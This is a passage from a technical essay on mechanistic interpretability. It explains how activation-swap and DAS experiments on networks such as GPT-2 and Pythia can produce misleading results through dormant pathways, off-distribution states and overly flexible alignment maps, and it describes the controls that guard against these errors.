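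Joint swaps also make it easier to change the output without isolating the variable. Shih and colleagues found that swapping at eight layers had more effect than swapping at one. With one direction per layer, the swaps produced on average 33% of the full effect on new colour facts, and with four directions they produced 84%. But the researchers also chose directions after shuffling the labels for strong and weak wording. These directions did at least as well as the correctly labelled ones in all 99 trials with two directions per layer, and in 66 of 99 with four. A joint swap therefore needs a control of the same size, chosen by the same procedure but with meaningless labels.

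## Successful swaps through pathways the network does not normally use

Swap results can be misleading when the network has two working pathways to a result, or when later components restore the output. They can also be misleading when a swap succeeds through a pathway that no ordinary input uses. This is mainly a risk when swapping a subspace, because a learned direction can combine activations that are unrelated in an ordinary run.

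### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this can happen. Suppose the base and source activations at a site differ along a direction $u$ that later layers ignore. Along a second direction $d$, at right angles to $u$, the activations are the same for every input, but later layers would respond if they changed. Swapping along either direction alone therefore doesn't change the output.

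Swapping along the mixture $v = (u + d)/\sqrt{2}$ can still change the output. If $\Delta$ is the source's activation vector minus the base's, the swap adds

$$(v \cdot \Delta)\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot \Delta)(u + d),$$

since $d \cdot \Delta = 0$. The difference along $u$ sets how far the activations move along $d$, and later layers respond to that movement. Here $d$ is a dormant pathway. Equal parts of $u$ and $d$ have the strongest effect. With weights $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the movement along $d$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

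The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units and computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has an output weight of 0. The second is always 0 but has a weight of 2. The third carries $x$ to the output. Now swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit, from a source with input $x'$ into a base with input $x$:

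1. The hidden states are $(x, 0, x)$ for the base and $(x', 0, x')$ for the source.
2. Their values along $v$ are $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $x'/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $(x' - x)/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives the change to the base, $\left(\frac{x'-x}{2}, \frac{x'-x}{2}, 0\right)$.
4. The new hidden state is $\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}, \frac{x'-x}{2}, x\right)$.
5. The output is $0 + 2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$.

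With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the new state is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $4 + 1 = 5$. The swap produces the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100% and testing other pairs would not reveal the problem. The third unit still holds the base's value of 1, and the output rises to 5 because the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run, is now 2.

### The same effect in GPT-2

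Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. Earlier work had traced how the model chooses the name. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second in the list. Three main heads in layers 9 and 10 use this information to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, and the earlier work found that it contributes little.

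The pairs differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, as a percentage of its original value. At 0% the difference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names, objects and places in a new sentence template.

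In an MLP block, the inert part of a learned direction can be calculated exactly. This block has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output matrix reduces to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space can't affect anything later. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so the inert part was defined there as whatever doesn't affect where the three name-copying heads attend.

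| Swapped part | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all activations at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the learned direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the inert part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

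Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction within it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depends on the direction's inert part. Without it, the swap removes only 13.5%. In the residual stream, removing the direction's inert part weakens the swap only a little, and swapping the whole vector also works.

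These numbers imply that the rest of the MLP activation has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. If that approximation holds here, the part of the MLP activation outside the learned direction must contribute about −8 − 47 = −55%. We could therefore also say that the block contains two strong signals about name order, which cancel in every ordinary run, and that the learned swap changes only one of them.

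Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but consider it less likely. In one experiment, they randomized the weights in a copy of the MLP block, learned a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the trained block did. The effect evidently does not require the weights learned in training, only that the block receives information about name order and can write to a direction that later heads read. Makelov and colleagues expect every MLP block between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those blocks held pairs of signals that happen to cancel.

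### The diagnostic and its limits

The table suggests a test for any direction learned inside an MLP block. Split the direction into an inert part, which the output matrix $W$ sends to zero, and an active part. A swap then changes the block's output by

$$(\Delta \cdot v_{\text{inert}} + \Delta \cdot v_{\text{active}})\,W v_{\text{active}}.$$

The first term in the brackets uses a difference that doesn't affect the network's output to cause a change that does. If swapping along the active part alone works about as well as before, this term mattered little. If the effect mostly disappears, the swap probably activated a dormant pathway. A second check is which part better distinguishes the two groups of inputs. In GPT-2's MLP, the inert part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the active part.

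Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to this test in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They apply it to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries $x$. The active part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along this part from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as sound.

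However, the 20% comes entirely from the length of the active part. The effect of a swap is proportional to the square of the direction's length, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has squared length 0.2. The GPT-2 experiment rescaled the active part to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Swapping along the rescaled direction, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, gives exactly 5.

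Rescaling doesn't fix the test in the toy network, because it gives the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ the same active part as the third unit, so both pass. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. The reply is therefore right that the test can't identify the illusion here. The fall from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2 is better evidence, because shortening the direction didn't cause it.

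### The other objections

A more general argument in the reply is that inert parts are normal. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to read all of them. A direction that follows this variation will therefore usually have an inert part. Even the residual stream direction in GPT-2 has one. This is a good reason to measure how much of the effect depends on the inert part, rather than check whether one exists.

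Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP result is too weak to need explaining. The swap flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right about 91% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A fall in the logit difference can make a small effect look large. If the right name has a probability of 50.5% and the wrong one 49.5%, moving 0.25 percentage points from the first to the second halves the logit difference but leaves the answer unchanged.

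That danger is small here, because the original logit difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without flipping it alone. Experiments in the reply support this point. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as writing the position of the names.

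Their objection to the comparison of activations is fair but minor. The separation along the inert part, like a probe's accuracy, isn't causal evidence, but the results in the table come from swaps and don't depend on the separation.

The reply makes a stronger case against a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on that same pair. As the reply points out, the high-level model here is just "return the source's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair may work for no other. Such a direction is no evidence of a variable that inputs share. But swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect in these cases either, so the experiment still shows how easily a search can find a direction that produces an answer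 at a site that doesn't normally supply it.

Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as interesting facts about a network's hidden causal structure rather than illusions, because they think a network can have several correct descriptions at once.

### When the labels depend on the basis

The toy network illustrates this, and Makelov and colleagues concede the point in their paper. We can describe the network's hidden state using any three perpendicular directions, not just its three units, and one such choice swaps the labels.

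| Direction | Value for input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $x$ | 0 | varies, but has no effect |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 2 | constant, but would have an effect |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $x$ | 1 | carries $x$ |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $x/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | carries $x$ |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-3x/\sqrt{6}$ | 0 | varies, but has no effect |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{3}$ | constant, but would have an effect |

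In the second set, the "illusory" direction carries $x$, and the original third unit is a mixture of a direction that has no effect and a dormant direction. Neither description is more correct unless we have a separate reason to treat individual units as special.

The toy network lacks the feature that makes the GPT-2 result suspicious, which is that swapping the whole site does nothing. We can add it by removing the third unit and letting $x$ reach the output directly, as it would through a residual stream:

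$$h = (x, 0), \qquad y = x + 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2.$$

Replacing the whole hidden state now leaves the output at $x$, but swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ still changes it to $x'$. The first result holds in any basis for the hidden layer. Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, for example, the layer contributes $x$ and $-x$, which always cancel. Whether we describe the layer as unused or as used twice with opposite effects, it passes nothing about $x$ to the output. Only a basis that mixed the hidden layer with the direct path could change this. Makelov and colleagues defend their reading of GPT-2 similarly, arguing that attention heads and MLP blocks do different jobs and that an explanation shouldn't mix their activations.

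The two sides disagree less about shared variables than their papers' titles suggest. Any two inputs to the original toy network share $x$ at the hidden layer, but the reply establishes that a swap can't identify one direction as the place where the network stores it. In GPT-2's MLP, by contrast, information about name order is present at the same site for both inputs, but later computation doesn't normally use it, so the inputs don't share the variable there. Makelov and colleagues establish that a learned swap can make it look as if they do. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP, which agrees with Makelov and colleagues about where the variable is shared.

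### Dormant pathways through attention

Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping activations in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. This works well at the last token, from which the model predicts the next word, but when the swap is made at an earlier token, information about the variable can still reach the output through other tokens.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested residual stream sites throughout six small language models, on 78 tasks. At each site, they compared swapping along a direction learned by DAS with swapping the whole vector, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. They measured each effect as a share of the change from replacing the entire input. At 4,630 sites, the whole-vector swap had no clear effect in the expected direction, but swapping along the DAS direction did at 4,300 of them. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% and nine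 in ten below 43%.

Much of this effect comes from a change in which tokens attention heads attend to. A head gives a token more weight if the token's vector has a high value along some direction the head responds to. Even if the source and base don't differ along that direction, a learned direction can combine it with another along which they do differ, so the swap raises the head's attention to the token. This is the same mixture of $u$ and $d$ as before, with an attention head in place of an MLP's output matrix.

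In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and the swap is meant to make its verdict negative. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the whole-vector swap produced at most 10% of the full change, while the learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%. Across all sites where the whole-vector swap had no clear effect, the same control removed 75% of the summed effect of the learned directions. Working in the residual stream is a useful precaution, but it doesn't rule out dormant pathways.

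Another precaution is to choose subspaces without looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose values are as independent as possible. It argues that swaps between them are reliable because independent values can combine freely, and that the illusion requires strongly dependent subspaces. The illusion in the toy network does involve such subspaces, since the value along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the rest of the hidden state each determine $x$. But the third unit is just as dependent on the first, so the criterion would also reject the direction that carries $x$ in the ordinary description.

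### Hidden states that no real input produces

No input to the toy network produces the swapped state $(3, 2, 1)$, because every real state has the form $(x, 0, x)$. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem and the illusion as one case of it.

The paper first shows that swaps can easily create states that no real input produces. Suppose the real states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Swapping coordinates always gives a real state only if the real states include every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. A filled rectangle aligned with the axes has this property, but a disc, an ellipse or a tilted rectangle doesn't.

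Grant and colleagues then compared real and altered activations in language models for three methods: Boundless DAS, which is the only one of the three that swaps activations, adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the matching real ones than two sets of real activations were from each other. This shows that altered activations differ from real ones, but not that any conclusion drawn from the altered ones was wrong.

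The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, and it can be harmless if they use a value only roughly. Suppose a network stores two related variables, and later layers use only whether the second is positive. The second is 2 when the first is low and 5 when the first is high, so a swap may combine a high first value with a second value of 2. No real input produces this combination, but the output is still correct because later layers treat 2 and 5 the same way.

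The harmful kind activates a component that is silent for real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs to a layer of three units, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if any unit is above zero and "B" otherwise. Real inputs produce only the first four states in the table. The next two are the class B states plus the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

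| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| first B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| average of the two A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

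Both altered states give the intended answer, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which no real input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

The extra activity may also have no visible effect until something else changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. The first altered state still gives A when the context value is low, but it gives C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, a range in which no real state would give C. A swap that gives the expected output on one set of prompts can therefore fail on another.

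The harm also depends on the claim. The first altered state is misleading evidence that the network recognises A by this difference, but it doesn't matter which unit is responsible if the claim is only that adding this vector makes the network answer A.

### Training the search to stay near real states

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they find real inputs that already have the combination of variable values the swap should create, and average their activations to obtain a target $h^*$. If $\hat{h}$ is the swapped state, training minimises

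$$L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)\right).$$

The first term is the usual disagreement with the predicted output, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of adding three numbers, swapping X + Y from (6, 3, 5) into (1, 4, 2) should give X + Y = 9 with Z = 2, so the target would be an average over inputs such as (6, 3, 2) and (4, 5, 2).

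On the price task from the original work on Boundless DAS, the swapped states moved closer to real ones with a small $\epsilon$, and the IIA didn't fall. Each swap required generating a matching input, because prices vary continuously and the dataset contained few exact matches.

A second test used artificial activations with ten classes and two known variables. Training used only closeness to the target along the directions assigned to each variable, not the output. The distance from real states was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and the IIA stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on a different set of classes.

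In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the penalty for unrealistic states gives a reason to prefer one direction when the output doesn't. For a swap from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$, the target is the real state $(5, 0, 5)$. The suspicious direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$, neither of which is a real state. Only a swap along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction in which real states vary, reaches the target exactly. This result doesn't depend on how we label the hidden units.

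An average can be a poor target for a swap. In the table above, the average of the two real A states gives the answer B, so a swap that matched it exactly would produce the wrong output. Averaging is safer if the real states with the same variable values form a single compact group. Grant and colleagues also note that the penalty reduces harmless and harmful differences alike, that they have tested the version for individual variables only on artificial data, and that they know of no reliable way to tell which differences are harmful.

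### Checks for one's own swaps

The most useful check is to swap the whole site on the same pairs, which takes little compute. If swapping the learned direction changes the output but swapping the whole site doesn't, the learned-direction swap isn't evidence that the network uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects with an error bar, measuring the whole-site swap both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and repeating the learned-direction swap with attention held fixed. These checks take at most five extra runs per pair.

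For a fair comparison, the two inputs should differ only in the variable, as they did in the test with the two names. Otherwise, other differences at the whole site may also change the output. An ordinary ratio doesn't guarantee that the direction is right, since in the toy network the suspicious direction and the whole hidden state have exactly the same effect. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the direction is wrong either. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

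If the site is inside an MLP block, the next step is to remove the inert part of the direction, rescale the rest to length 1 and repeat the swap. If much of the effect disappears, the original swap may have worked through a pathway the network does not normally use, especially if swapping the whole site has no effect. If the effect remains, that is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the direction, because both kinds of direction pass this test in the toy network.

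The experimenter should also compare the swapped states with the states produced by real inputs that have the predicted combination of values, using the distance between two sets of real states as a baseline. Because average distances can hide a small movement along a sensitive direction, the experimenter should also look for neurons that are active after the swap but never for the matching real inputs. If the states differ, Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the swap in varied contexts, since its effect may appear only in some of them.

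A related assumption is that a component's effect stays the same when other components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that swapping one site at a time generally can't test this. Suppose component A feeds component B. Swapping A lets B change in response, and swapping B leaves A unchanged, so these swaps never produce most combinations of the two. Two mechanisms can therefore behave the same in every combination the swaps produce and differently in others.

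Their test takes four runs. If $y(a, b)$ is the logit difference when the two components have outputs $a$ and $b$, and a prime marks a replacement output, the experimenter calculates

$$\big[y(a', b') - y(a', b)\big] - \big[y(a, b') - y(a, b)\big].$$

The result is zero if replacing B's output has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the GPT-2 name task, using a head that writes the position signal as A and a head that copies the name as B. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts met its preset limits in all eight sentence templates. They consider the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Because the test sets both outputs directly, it can create combinations that no real input produces, so this test also needs the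 comparison with real states.

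## Successful swaps produced by the search for an alignment

A search for an alignment can also succeed because the experimenter's map from activations to variables does some of the computing, and that map, unlike a dormant pathway, is not part of the network. DAS fits a rotation that can have millions of entries, and some researchers fit even more flexible maps. The resulting IIA measures the network and the map together, so we need a way to tell how much each contributed.

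### A variable that exists only in the map

Take a network that stores two numbers, X and Y, in two hidden units and outputs their sum:

$$h = (X, Y), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2.$$

A rotation isn't the only reversible way to re-describe this hidden state. We could also use the map

$$\varphi(h_1, h_2) = (h_1,\ h_2 - h_1^2), \qquad \varphi^{-1}(a, v) = (a,\ v + a^2).$$

Now consider a strange algorithm that first computes $v = Y - X^2$ and then returns $X + X^2 + v$. Its answer is always X + Y, so it solves the task. To test whether the second new coordinate holds $v$, we swap it from the source (1, 6) into the base (2, 7):

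1. The base has $v = 7 - 4 = 3$, and the source has $v = 6 - 1 = 5$.
2. The swap keeps the base's first coordinate and takes the source's $v$, which gives (2, 5).
3. Mapping this back gives the hidden state (2, 5 + 4) = (2, 9).
4. The network outputs 11, and the algorithm also predicts 2 + 4 + 5 = 11.

Neither original run gives 11, and the prediction is also right for every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. Testing new inputs wouldn't reveal a problem, and neither would comparing the swapped state with real ones, because (2, 9) is the state the network produces for the input (2, 9). But the network never squares anything. The map subtracts the square before the swap and adds it back afterwards, so any two inputs appear to share a variable that only the map computes.

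A rotation can't do this, because it can't square a number. But a linear map that isn't a rotation can turn Y − X into a coordinate in the same way, and the swaps will then match an algorithm that returns 2X + (Y − X).

### Any algorithm and almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the map in each layer can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

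1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one vector that the later layers turn into that answer, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
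5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but this seems rare.

The proof builds the map in two stages. The first gives every ordinary hidden state new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the whole state. A single real number can do this because there are more real numbers than inputs and no two inputs share a state. Each coordinate therefore determines the input and the value of any variable computed from it.

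The second stage handles swaps, which the network that adds X, Y and Z can again illustrate, with the base (1, 4, 2) and the source (6, 3, 5). After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary state has this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused state. If the swapped coordinate is hypothesized to hold X + Y, the map sends the combination to a state from which the later layers output 11. If it is hypothesized to hold X, the map sends the combination to a state that leads to 12. There are always enough unused states, because a small change to a vector that leads to 11 gives another vector that does too.

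Here the network only needs to preserve the input and have some state from which it outputs 11. The map computes the answer the algorithm would give and selects a state that produces it.

This also explains the fifth condition. The map and its inverse cancel out when nothing is swapped, so the network must get the answer right by itself. After a swap, the map can supply the answer, so even a network that can't do the task may score well.

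If an alignment map makes every swap succeed, an interchange graph built with it is useless for grouping inputs. All inputs form one clique, whichever variable the experimenter chose. The clique would include both inputs that the network answers from memory and inputs that it answers by doing the addition.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Building it requires knowing every input and every swap in advance. Gradient descent might not find such a map, and a learned version might fail on new inputs.

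### What learned maps can do

To find out, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The first swaps individual neurons. The second is a rotation, as in DAS. The third is a reversible network, which splits a vector into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes, in each of its layers,

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(y_1)$ and then $F(x_2)$ undoes the layer exactly. The squaring map is the simple case in which $F$ is zero and $G(y_1) = -y_1^2$.

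The first new experiment reused the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality relations fell sharply by the third hidden layer, as in the original DAS experiment. When a ten-layer reversible network replaced the rotations, the IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. The results with rotations had seemed to show where the model represents the two relations, but the reversible network removed that evidence by succeeding in every layer.

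In networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the larger two models learn the task, but with a reversible map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

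The search failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object to a site and computes the answer from there. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with all three kinds of map. The reversible map never exceeded 55% even on its own training data of 1.28 million swaps. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data to 1,000 swaps, the map scored over 99% on them, so it had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 answers but not to learn the general rule.

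### The case for rotations

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. The best evidence for this comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three facts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which states whether two objects are equal. The answer is

$$(a \land b) \lor (b \land c) = b \land (a \lor c).$$

The two sides are always equal, but computing them involves different intermediate variables. An algorithm based on the left side stores $a \land b$ and $b \land c$, while one based on the right side stores $b$ and $a \lor c$. Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to use each algorithm, by including swaps in the training and rewarding the answers that the algorithm predicts. They then tested both networks for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA from the second hidden layer onwards.

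| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a \land b) \lor (b \land c)$ | the same | 100% | nearly 100% |
| $(a \land b) \lor (b \land c)$ | $b \land (a \lor c)$ | 75% | nearly 100% |
| $b \land (a \lor c)$ | the same | 100% | 100% |
| $b \land (a \lor c)$ | $(a \land b) \lor (b \land c)$ | 65% | 100% |

Half of the swaps should change the output, so a site with no effect on the output would score 50%. Rotations clearly separate the right algorithm from the wrong one, but the reversible network doesn't. But this test is fairly favourable to rotations, because the training placed each variable in its own group of neurons. A network trained on ordinary examples could represent the variables in a form that suits rotations less well.

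An attention head or MLP block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can pick out a value stored along a direction in a single step. A value that takes ten layers of a reversible network to extract may be present in the activations but unavailable to the next layer. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, and they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

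Some smaller networks are exceptions. Geiger and colleagues mention recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which store a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position as the vector's length. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line. No rotation can separate them, so a linear test would miss a variable that the network uses.

When a rotation fails and a flexible map succeeds, as in the third layer of the equality network, the network may store the variable in a non-linear form, or the map may have built it. We can't tell which from IIA. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their paper's title. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage.

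Sutter and colleagues think even a rotation may learn part of the task, because in some of the name experiments rotations had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. DAS directions can also overfit to particular words. On the colour questions, however, the DAS score seems to depend little on the method's freedom to choose directions, since PLOT did almost as well with principal components. Chang and colleagues still caution that a high IIA supports the match only for the pairs tested, and doesn't establish that the high-level model describes the network exactly.

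### Putting a price on complexity

We could prefer simple maps instead of banning non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters show what comparing maps by simplicity might look like, with simpler maps becoming sufficient as the model learned the name task. The model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map achieved a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model.

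A curve like this is more informative than a single score because it shows how complex the map must be to reach a given IIA. But nobody has a principled way to decide how large a gain in IIA justifies adding a layer to the map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who used probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

The number of layers can also be a poor measure of complexity. The squaring map needs only one layer and one simple function, so most penalties would barely count against it. Its extra complexity shows only when we count the algorithm as well. "Store X and Y, then add them" is shorter than "subtract the square of X from Y, then add it back", and it needs no special map. I think it is better to compare the algorithm and map together, although this requires a common way to measure their lengths.

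### Reading a trained network's score against a random one's

To see what the search can do when there is nothing to find, the experimenter fits the same kind of map to a network of the same shape with random, untrained weights, training the map on the same pairs and for the same amount of time.

Suppose a reversible map scores 99% for the equality relations in a trained network, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of map can score 80% on a random network, so 30 of the 49 points above guessing can be reached without the network having learned anything.

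The other 19 points aren't a reliable measure of what the network learned. For the two smallest Pythia models, the IIA was lower after full training than before it, so the same subtraction would give a negative amount of learning. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training these models compress their activations in a way that makes the input harder to recover. A random network has not been trained to discard any information, which makes it easy to fit with a flexible map.

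A random network is therefore more useful for testing the experiment than for providing a baseline score to subtract. If the search succeeds on it, the experiment is too easy and the trained network's score means little. The experimenter should restrict the map or make the test harder until the search fails on the random network, and only then look at the trained one.

Sutter and colleagues did this with the name task. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to fit the map. In a follow-up, the two sets of sentences shared no names. The table shows the results for the model with 410 million parameters.

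| Network | Map | IIA with familiar names | IIA with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| random weights | reversible network | perfect | low, no alignment found |
| fully trained | reversible network | perfect | perfect |
| fully trained | rotation | close to perfect | fairly high |

With familiar names, the reversible map scores perfectly on both the trained and the random network, so its score on the trained one is not evidence that training produced the variable. With new names, the map succeeds only on the trained network. There it must be relying on something the model learned, perhaps a common form for storing the roles of different names. On the random network, the map had probably learned to handle each name separately.

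This comparison supports requiring an alignment to generalise to new inputs, but those inputs need to be more than new combinations of old parts. Even completely new parts may not be enough. In the equality task, every test object was a new random vector, and the random networks still reached 80%. Equality is simple enough that the map can learn to compute it from the preserved inputs. The squaring map generalises perfectly for the same reason.

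A higher score on a trained network than on a random one also doesn't show that the trained network uses the variable in the hypothesis. In the task with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the reversible map scored nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm on trained networks and new objects. The experimenter therefore needs a second control, which tests the trained network for a different algorithm that gives the same answers. If that algorithm scores just as well, the result doesn't favour either.

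Both controls depend on a search that might fail. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to a random model with 31 million parameters, the training loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. Stopping at step 5,000 would have made the random network look like a much better control than it was. They repeated the main experiment on five models trained from different random seeds and found no alignment for one that had learned the task, even with a complex map. It is worth fitting maps to several random networks and training each map for at least as long as the map for the real network.

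### Many explanations for one small network

All these controls are meant to remove false alignments, but they don't guarantee that only one alignment will be left. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there are often a great many. They used networks so small that they could try almost every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

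There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. It could also check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas, even with a limit on their length.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap test for its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. In the other, they started with the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR when the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

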